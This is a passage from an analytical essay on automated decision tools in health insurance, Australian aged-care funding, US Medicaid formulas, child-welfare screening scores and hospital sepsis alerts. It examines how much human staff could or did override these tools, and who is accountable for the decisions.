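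Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer will pay. When they don't match, the claim goes to a company physician to deny. A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that physicians denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna replies that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. It says the tool covers routine, low-cost services and operates after patients have received them, so it does not deny anyone care. A federal judge in California let part of the suit go ahead in 2025. The patients' request to proceed as a class was due in October 2026, and written arguments on it will continue until February 2027.

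Cigna's point about timing is valid but limited. Receiving an unexpected bill is different from having to leave a nursing facility, although the bill may make a patient reluctant to have the next test. The average time per claim is also less conclusive than it sounds. A physician who spent one minute confirming that a rule applied to a batch of 50 identical claims would average 1.2 seconds per claim, and reading them one at a time might add nothing.

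If one of the 50 patients has a second diagnosis that justifies the test, a physician who approves the batch cannot notice it. The physician could defend the rule but could not explain the decision about that patient, because no one decided that case separately. It would be more honest for the record to name whoever wrote the rule.

### Denial rates before and after naviHealth

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). According to the report, as cited by Riebel and colleagues, UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in July 2019. The magistrate judge relied on the rise in denials when she ordered UnitedHealth to produce older records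 for comparison.

The figures do not isolate the model's effect, because UnitedHealth introduced the tool together with a new company, naviHealth, which had its own staff, training and procedures. The denial rates also concern prior authorization, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about patients whose coverage ended after they had been admitted. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization.

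The company next says that coordinators have not used the tool for "any aspect" of prior authorization reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some aspect before then. If denials fell after May 2023 and nothing else had changed, the tool had probably contributed to them. If denials stayed as high, naviHealth's other practices were more likely the cause.

UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so these settings offer another good comparison with nursing-facility care. If, for example, denials of nursing-facility care had risen by 14 percentage points and denials for the other two settings by 12, most of the increase would have nothing to do with the model. If denials for the other two had hardly changed, the case against the model would be much stronger. UnitedHealth argued that records on those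 two settings were irrelevant because it did not use the model there.

The Senate investigators also looked at other software, including a tool for approving requests automatically and a proposed machine learning tool to flag denials that patients were likely to appeal. An insurer could use these flags to recheck doubtful cases. It could also use them to take more care only with patients likely to appeal, which would improve its record on appeal without changing decisions for anyone else.

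### What overturned denials can prove

The lawsuit's best-known claim, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, is based on the share of appealed denials that patients won. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

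National data cover far more appeals but have the same weakness. KFF's figures for 2024 imply that Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those. Multiplying the two gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

or about 9%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so the overall error rate depends almost entirely on how many of those were wrong:

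| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7%, as among those appealed | 81% |
| All | 98% |

The table counts every reversal as a corrected error and every denial upheld on appeal as right, though either assumption may sometimes be wrong. If a provider left out a document and sent it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to approve the appeal. The true figure could be somewhat below 9%. It is unlikely to be near 98%, since some people presumably don't appeal because they or their doctors accept the decision. But others are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or have already paid for the care themselves.

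The minimum is higher for skilled nursing facilities. The inspector general found that patients appealed 18% of denied admissions in June 2024 and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all such denials. That is a poor record for decisions that a qualified professional had to review before they took effect. The insurers' own reversals also raise doubts about those reviews. The figure covers only refused admissions, so it does not measure how often insurers ended stays too soon.

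A better way to estimate the error rate is to draw a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed, and have independent physicians review them. The inspector general did this for a 2022 report, using denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict a month after that week, so the result can't show whether the model raised the error rate, but it could serve as a baseline if the study were repeated.

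Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not show who or what caused them. The reviewers would also need to know which cases involved a model, what it predicted and whether staff departed from it. An insurer with a 13% error rate might have a bad model that physicians often correct or a good one that careless physicians misuse, and appeal statistics would not show which.

### Medicare's own trial of outside reviewers

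Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, made little use of prior authorization until recently. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, while the traditional programme made fewer than 400,000, or about one for every hundred people in it. Traditional Medicare began to expand its use in January 2026, when CMS started a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

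CMS hired technology companies to review requests for a limited list of services that it considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The companies may use AI to assess a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse it. Providers can resubmit a refused request with more evidence. They can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

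The companies receive a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, and CMS adjusts that share for the quality of their work. Suppose a company's share is 10% and it reviews a request for a $10,000 procedure. It earns $1,000 if it prevents the procedure, whether or not that decision is correct, and nothing if it approves it. Ten minutes of a clinician's time might cost $40. The company has an obvious reason to pay for the ten minutes needed to get a clinician's signature on a denial, but much less reason to pay for another ten in which the clinician might find grounds to approve.

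The quality adjustment could offset this incentive if CMS checked enough refusals and took back more than the company gained from the wrongful ones. For example, if the company gained $1,000 from each wrongful refusal and CMS detected one in five, CMS would have to charge more than $5,000 for each one it detected. The human-review rule does not offset the incentive by itself, because the clinician who signs the refusal works for the company that profits from it.

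## Government home-care formulas in Australia and the United States

The Australian government told assessors in writing that they may not change the level of support a formula assigns under Support at Home, its public home-care programme. There is therefore no disagreement about whether staff can depart from the formula, as there is between UnitedHealth and its patients over that company's model. Support at Home began on 1 November 2025, along with a new Aged Care Act, and pays for cleaning, personal care, nursing and similar help so that older people can go on living at home.

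The formula is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), the digital form that assessors fill in when someone applies. It seems to be a rules-based algorithm, as the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it, although some critics describe it as AI. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the programme, was "not aware" of any AI in the assessments. Assessors have to accept the result either way.

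### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor interviews the applicant using a long series of questions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *IAT user guide* (2026) includes sections on who else lives in the household, whether the applicant has a carer or cares for someone else, and what medical treatments and health conditions the applicant has. The tool also contains 11 validated scales, which are standard questionnaires that researchers have tested. The assessor uses whichever apply, such as the Geriatric Depression Scale or a test of memory.

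The algorithm then works in three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information. The first measures how much the applicant can do alone. The second measures how well the applicant's needs are already being met, for example by a daughter who cooks. The third identifies compounding factors, which make someone harder to support than others with the same two scores.

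The Aged Care Rules 2025, as published in September 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), convert the results into one of eight funding levels. People with lighter needs get basic help through the Commonwealth Home Support Programme (CHSP). In the table, a higher score means the person is more independent or has more needs met.

| Functional independence | Needs met | No significant compounding factors | Significant compounding factors |
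|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | Level 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

HealthTimes puts yearly funding at about A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8, an average increase of about A$9,600 per level.

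Suppose a widow scores 25 for independence and 28 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors. The table puts her at level 3. If the assessor had judged her slightly less able at a single task, her independence score would have been 24, which would have put her at level 6. Any formula with cut-offs produces some jumps, but three levels is a large change to depend on how an assessor scores one answer.

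The Rules only partly set out the third layer. They list the six groups of questions that count towards it: cognition and medical matters, social circumstances, bladder and bowel problems, the carer's situation, psychological state, and physical health and frailty. But they omit the regression equations, which weight each answer based on patterns in past data. An official confirmed the omission in an email of 19 October 2025. With her two scores and a copy of the Rules, the widow could work out that she belonged at level 3 or level 4, but not which.

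The same official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. This was a fair description for the department, which could examine its own equations, but it didn't help the widow or the assessor who visited her at home.

A second algorithm determines how soon the money arrives by adding up points for the applicant's circumstances. Living alone and cognitive impairment each earn one point, and an urgent need for services earns two. The "urgent" category starts at five points. A woman with dementia who lives alone and urgently needs help gets four points for those circumstances, which puts her in the "high" category below it unless something else on the list, such as a long wait, adds to her total.

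### How assessors lost the override

An assessment delegate, not the assessor, formally approves the services and sets the level, usually based on what the assessor recorded. The delegate is a person to whom the government has given decision-making power under the Act. Documents from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show how the department limited what assessors and delegates could do.

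The department planned to release a new version of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. The announcement told staff not to use the override function to change someone's ongoing home-support level, such as from level 3 to level 4. Staff could still override the tool to recommend a short-term programme, which could be restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care after a hospital stay. They could also recommend residential care, as long as they weren't also recommending ongoing home support.

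Officials had talking points for telephoning the organisations that employ the assessors. If the tool recommended level 5, the assessor would accept it. The prepared answers ruled out an exception for First Nations applicants, although assessors were to consider culturally appropriate scales. If asked whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances, officials were to describe the three layers and explain that people with similar characteristics would get the same funding.

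The override button stayed in the software, but an assessor who used it would have to enter a reason, and from 1 November the department would regularly check how assessors were using it. It would raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. The audit office values those contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years, so the organisations had good reason to make their staff follow the guidance even without a threat. UnitedHealth's patients allege that the company monitored coordinators in much the same way, but they have spent years trying to get the records, whereas the Australian department described its policy in its own briefing notes.

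The department's reason for the change was that a delegate has no legal power to approve a level other than the one set by section 81-10 of the Rules, the source of the table above, which specifies exactly which scores lead to which level. The text of the section appears to support this, but the government had made the Rules only weeks earlier and could have included an exception. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged care assessment manual* (2026) describes its contents as partly mandatory for assessment teams and cautions that it is not legal advice on individual circumstances, which assessors could no longer act on.

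### What the 2023 trial tested

The briefing notes included the question of how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the correct result. The answer began with the algorithm's data, more than 22,000 assessments that assessors had collected in a three-month trial starting in April 2023. The department then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data.

Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were complete, valid and free of bias, but not the model the department was building from them. It assessed the data mainly for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. It described the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker as "out of scope". At that stage, the firm understood that the department would test the model thoroughly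 and then decide how much responsibility a person should keep.

The data also had gaps. Assessors completed the two incontinence scales and the depression scale for fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those scales, which is reasonable. Assessors also made very little use of the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. Continence, mood and cognition all feed into the compounding factors, which the public could not see, so that layer may have had the least evidence behind it.

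A Senate hearing heard evidence that no one had trialled the algorithm before its rollout, according to Aged Care Guide. The department's trial of 22,000 assessments doesn't contradict this, because it gathered answers for building a formula. Testing the formula would have meant comparing the levels it assigned with what skilled assessors thought the same people needed.

Aged Care Insite makes a further objection, that each of the 11 scales has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each scale were wrong for 5% of people, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57%:

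0.95^11 = 0.57

That overstates the problem, since assessors use only the scales that apply. With three scales the figure is 86%, and many errors would not move anyone across a cut-off. The article's other, more serious point is that there are no studies of how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so neither the department nor its critics can say how often the level is wrong.

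### Whose mistake a wrong level is

The department's main defence is consistency between assessors, which is part of the general case for uniform rules. Funding is also limited, so if assessors could raise funding levels freely, other people might wait longer. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded with similar arguments and stressed the assessor's role in supplying the information.

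The department went further when complaints reached the national press. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, it attributes inappropriate results to what assessors entered, and Ryan replies that the department has "missed the point". Both positions have merit. If an assessor records that a man can shower alone when he can't, the assessor has made a mistake and the formula's result will reflect it. But if every answer is correct and the level is still too low, the assessor has done the job properly and can do nothing more. Blaming the assessor in that case would be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

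Figures on formal reviews support the department a little. An applicant has 28 days to ask for a review of the level. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes that add up to 541 requests:

| Outcome of the review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself, 59% led to a change. A reviewing official presumably has to apply the same table as the delegate, so many of the changes probably corrected a wrong answer in the assessment. As with American insurance appeals, the percentage cannot be extended to people who never asked for a review. It also does not show why 215 people withdrew. Some may have obtained a corrected assessment in the meantime, and others may have given up.

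In mid-2026 the department made errors easier to fix by adding a function that allowed editing after an assessment. Until then, a delegate who found an error had to request a correction within 42 days of the decision. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert objected that the function was inefficient and left deeper questions about the tool unanswered. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) made a similar criticism. Both trade publications had campaigned against the IAT, but the criticism is sound.

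Editing can also do harm if assessors use it in place of the override they lost. The widow's assessor might be sure that she needs far more than level 3. The assessor cannot change the level, but can reopen the form, reconsider how well she manages the stairs, and lower her independence score from 25 to 24, which gives her level 6. The assessor has then overridden the formula by adjusting an observation to reach a chosen level, but the record shows that level as the formula's result. There is no evidence of how often this happens, if it happens at all. An open override would leave a stated reason that someone could check, and would keep altered answers out of the data the department uses to refine its algorithm.

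Opposition to the rule grew through the year. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed a letter asking for human oversight to return, and the Australian Human Rights Commission called oversight, transparency and review essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill to restore assessors' override power, but they still did not have it in late October.

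### The Ombudsman's findings and the Senate inquiry

On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the IAT that found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman considered the IAT a "technological black box" without more transparency.

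The official had written the opposite a year earlier, but both statements can be true, because the department could trace any result through its equations while nobody outside could. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. That is the right test, because if the widow's adviser can enter her answers and get level 3, the adviser can also find out which answer kept her from level 4.

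The investigation did not examine whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received wrong results. Its findings concern the department's conduct and do not prove that the formula gives people too little. The department replied that, in addition to the 2023 trial, more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law.

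The main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to reach Parliament in the first half of that year. The review could settle the question the Ombudsman left open if it had experienced assessors judge a random sample of applicants without seeing the formula's levels.

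A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion in an interim report. It called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), a short summary by a doctor who writes about medical AI. The committee also found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and pushing people into hospital or residential care too early. This claim is stronger than the Ombudsman's and harder to establish, because many older people enter hospital whatever help they have. Yesil adds that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place. Every applicant would then depend on having an assessor willing to use the override.

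### The comparison with Robodebt

Critics have likened the IAT to Robodebt, the best-known failure of automated government in Australia. Aged Care Guide reports that one of them is Peter Willcocks, who advises the government on aged care. Barnold Law (2021) reproduces an Ombudsman's account of Robodebt, which began in 2015 and looked for welfare overpayments. By April 2017 the Ombudsman had reported problems with the programme's fairness and transparency.

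Robodebt took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigned the student an income of A$500 for every fortnight, including those on benefits. The student appeared to have hidden A$6,500 and had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

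Both schemes removed a check that staff used to make and gave people results they could not easily dispute. The Ombudsman found that the department, in its use of the IAT, had failed to follow two recommendations that the Robodebt royal commission made to prevent a repetition. The first was that people should be able to challenge an automated decision and read a plain explanation of it, and that the government should publish the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions. Officials knew about the first, since the email of 19 October 2025 discusses it by number.

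Robodebt's averaging had no proper basis in social security law, as the government conceded in court in 2019, but the IAT's table is part of the law. A delegate who applies the table is doing what the law requires, so an applicant who wants a different result may have to persuade Parliament or the minister, whereas a Robodebt victim could go to court.

### Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states had tried home-care formulas a decade earlier. Both programmes were part of Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, and both led to lawsuits.

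Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help to give. The state then switched to a tool that used the nurse's answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported her story in *The Verge* in 2018. When people asked why their hours had fallen, nurses could only reply that the computer had decided.

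The explanation came out when Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, took the state to court and lawyers questioned the tool's designer. The company that built the software had used a version that did not account properly for diabetes, and it had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people, in most cases by reducing their hours. Neither the nurses nor the officials who answered complaints had known about it, and the patients had no way to find it.

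De Liban also described an assessor who recorded that a client had no foot problems, which was true because the client's foot had been amputated. The formula produced the wrong result from an accurate answer. Australia's department could not have traced that kind of error to a careless assessor.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula. A trial judge ruled the formula invalid in 2018 because the agency had adopted it without properly notifying the public. The ruling concerned procedure, so the agency could have adopted the same formula again, errors included, by giving proper notice. Australia's table, which the government issued as formal Rules, would probably have survived a similar challenge.

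Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, some of them received notices that their budgets had fallen by 20% or 30%, with no explanation. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the formula, which was a spreadsheet, the state called it a trade secret. After a judge ordered its release, the lawyers' experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of missing or nonsensical entries, and had built the formula on the rest.

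In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the federal court held that the formula produced arbitrary results and so violated the constitutional right to due process, which includes a fair chance to contest the loss of a benefit. The court ordered the state to fix the formula and give people a workable way to challenge their budgets. An earlier order had already stopped many of the cuts until the state could explain them. Under a settlement in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

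The Idaho case is the more useful precedent for someone who accepts that a government may use a formula but thinks this one is bad. Australia had 22,000 assessments, many more than Idaho, but the Idaho case suggests that the number matters less than which answers were missing and whether anyone tested the result.

### Who was answerable

In all three programmes, an assessor spoke to the person and a formula set the amount. The assessors were responsible for recording answers accurately, but they could not fairly be held responsible for the amount because they had no authority to change it and, in Arkansas, did not know how the tool calculated it.

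The Arkansas agency chose the tool, and a contractor introduced the coding error. By Thompson's standard, the agency's managers are responsible too, since they should have known that such errors were likely in new software. They could have checked by comparing old and new care hours for people with each diagnosis. A sudden drop for everyone with cerebral palsy would have stood out. In Idaho, the same officials had built the formula, discarded the records and refused to disclose the method, so fewer parties could have been responsible.

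Both US states answered to a court that could order them to stop. In Australia, the Ombudsman can question the department and criticise it publicly but can only recommend remedies, and the department has so far declined the main one. Any consequences would have to come from Parliament or voters. This is still accountability in Bovens's sense, but it is weak for a man in his nineties waiting for help with showering.

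Responsibility is easier to assign for an openly binding rule than for a hidden override. In the rehabilitation case, a patient would first have to discover that a prediction had set her end date, and then work out which of several people had allowed that. Australian applicants know that a formula set their level and that the government made the formula binding. The delegate's name on a decision could still lead applicants to think that someone weighed their case, so the notice should state that the delegate could not choose the level.

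The harder problem is that nobody is accountable for how a binding rule fits a particular person. The minister can defend the table in general, and the assessor can defend each answer, but neither has to defend giving this widow level 3. If she has a need that the questions do not cover, no one in the process can both recognize it and act on it. More disclosure would help her understand the result, but to change it, someone would need authority to depart from the table, or the government would have to add the missing question.

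The review route planned for January 2027 may give someone that authority, depending on how narrowly the government defines exceptional circumstances. A definition limited to rare diseases would leave out most people whose needs the formula might measure wrongly, such as the widow one point above a cut-off.

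## Logs, interviews and surveys of staff who work with model outputs

Unlike Australian assessors, who lost the power to depart from their formula, screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, kept the power to override their tool. A software fault later let researchers see how screeners had used that power. Green cites this tool as one whose errors staff were often able to override.

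### Faulty scores at a child-abuse hotline

When someone reports a child at risk, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Starting in August 2016, the screener also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, for how likely the child was to be reported again or removed from home. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the software marked the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

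The fault made some database queries return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Most of the errors were small, and they usually made the score too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores displayed for 11,802 reports with the ones the software should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations look justified, because the county later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

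This shows that a low score did not determine the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the screeners noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score could have produced much the same pattern, because the caller's account and the county's records already pointed to a higher risk.

The evidence on wrong "mandatory" flags is weaker. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests some resistance. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), compared the mistaken flags with similar unflagged cases and found signs that staff tended to follow the flags. Both findings could be true if staff only partly resisted the flags. But the later analysis included just 41 mistaken flags, and with so few cases, a rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 72%.

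The screeners worked in much better conditions than the physician in the rehabilitation case. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) puts the average call at 25 to 35 minutes, including the report. Screeners heard the caller and entered the details before the score appeared, and they could look up the family's correct history in databases. They did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. Many of their decisions made up for it, but nobody learned from those decisions that the tool was broken.

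Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experienced screeners were better than newer ones at making up for wrong scores. Screeners hired before the tool arrived did investigate more cases at every score, and their newer colleagues' decisions followed the score more closely.

The county's figures also bear on the argument that overrides are unfair, because human discretion there narrowed a racial gap, unlike in the courts that Green describes. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that, if the tool alone had selected the same number of cases, it would have picked 66% of the reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. Staff who saw the scores investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points, the same as before the tool arrived. These figures don't establish which children needed an investigation.

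### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Logs record decisions without the reasons for them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of the discussions in which decisions were made. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment, spending about 12 minutes on each. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, and those teams were supposed to open it only after their first discussion.

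The score changed two decisions. In both, the team had planned to take no further action until it saw a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. Otherwise, caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and never questioned them. They called middling scores "useless", and when a score differed from their judgment, they looked for reasons it might be wrong. Across the reports, the scores had no significant link to the decisions.

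Some of their reasons were good. The tool used only past records, so it could not account for an injury described in the current report. Other reasons rested on a misunderstanding. One caseworker guessed that a score was low because the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers clearly made these decisions themselves and can fairly answer for them, but they could not have accurately explained why they had set the score aside.

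In Allegheny County, by contrast, the tool changed decisions, mainly for cases in the mandatory range. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated 65% of such cases before the tool arrived and 77% afterwards. Staff in Douglas County did not have to act on the score. The difference between the counties may therefore be due less to the score itself than to Allegheny County's rule, which made closing a case harder than opening one. Still, one Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". The Douglas County study covers only the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

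### How often nurses follow hospital alerts

Hospital logs usually show high response rates. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego where a model alerted nurses to possible sepsis. Over five months, nurses answered about 55% of the alerts with "will notify MD immediately" and closed only 5.9% without an answer. For most of the rest, they presumably chose another reply, such as that they suspected no infection or that treatment had already begun.

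Each nurse received fewer than two of these alerts a month, which may be why so few went unanswered. The designers also programmed the model to withhold a prediction when a patient was too unlike those in its training data. The death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers expected without the alerts. However, the study had no comparison group from the same months, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant improvement.

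Staff can respond to an alert without being influenced by it. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports on 2,643 alerts from a simple rule-based system in a maternity unit. Nurses left fewer than 1% unanswered, but the most common response, at 52%, was that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way, so in those cases the nurse probably learned nothing new from the alert.

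The same problem affects a trial of software that predicts pressure sores. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* reports that nurses wrote a care plan for 101 of the 128 patients whom the software flagged, or 79%. But 29 patients had a plan before the first alert. If those 29 are among the 101, nurses wrote plans after an alert for only 72 of the flagged patients, or 56%. They might have written some of those 72 plans without the alert.

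In another pilot, reported in *Implementation of Clinical Algorithms in Complex Wound Care*, nurses followed 85.3% of an algorithm's treatment recommendations when they completed a full assessment. This agreement rate does not show how much the algorithm influenced them.

Hospitals may be wrong to blame staff for a low response rate to alerts. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* found that patients did worse where staff responded to fewer alerts, although staff did not have to respond. Ignoring alerts may have harmed those patients, or the wards with the fewest staff may have both missed more alerts and given worse care.

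### Adam Hart's refusal

A log could easily have listed the nurse Adam Hart as noncompliant. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that he was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The hospital's protocol required fast action, so the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

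Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he warned that a large volume might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The woman may have had sepsis, as the alert warned, and still have been a poor candidate for a large volume of fluid. The danger came from the protocol, which turned a sepsis warning into an order for fluids. A more accurate model would not have fixed that. If Hart had obeyed, the chart would have listed him as the nurse who gave the fluids, and he would have had to explain a treatment he had argued against.

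A physician also happened to be within earshot. Hart knew the relevant fact and how to interpret it, but he could not order a different treatment himself. He could only refuse, which may put a nurse's job at risk where no law or contract protects the refusal.

This is one nurse's account of an event from several years ago, and the view that the fluids could have been life-threatening is his. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That may be its policy, but the charge nurse treated the alert as a reason to overrule a colleague who had examined the patient.

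Hart's story also shows a weakness in the San Diego results. Boussina and colleagues counted it as an improvement that 59.3% of patients with septic shock or low blood pressure received a standard volume of fluid within three hours, compared with an expected 53.9%. That may well be better care for most of these patients. But a nurse who withheld fluid for a good reason could lower the figure just as much as one who forgot.

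### Why nurses distrust sepsis alerts

Much of the distrust of sepsis alerts goes back to a model made by Epic, a company whose records software many US hospitals use. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test with poor results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, in earlier research on hospital patients, the model caught 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

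One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help. Scientific American reports Epic's response that studies in clinical settings found the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better. Both points have some support. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at one hospital in which patients did better with the first version, though nobody has shown that the result holds elsewhere.

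*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The researchers set both the new and old versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

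Even the new version may seem worse to nurses than those figures suggest, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted each prediction separately and found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can reduce the number of false alerts by silencing repeats for some hours.

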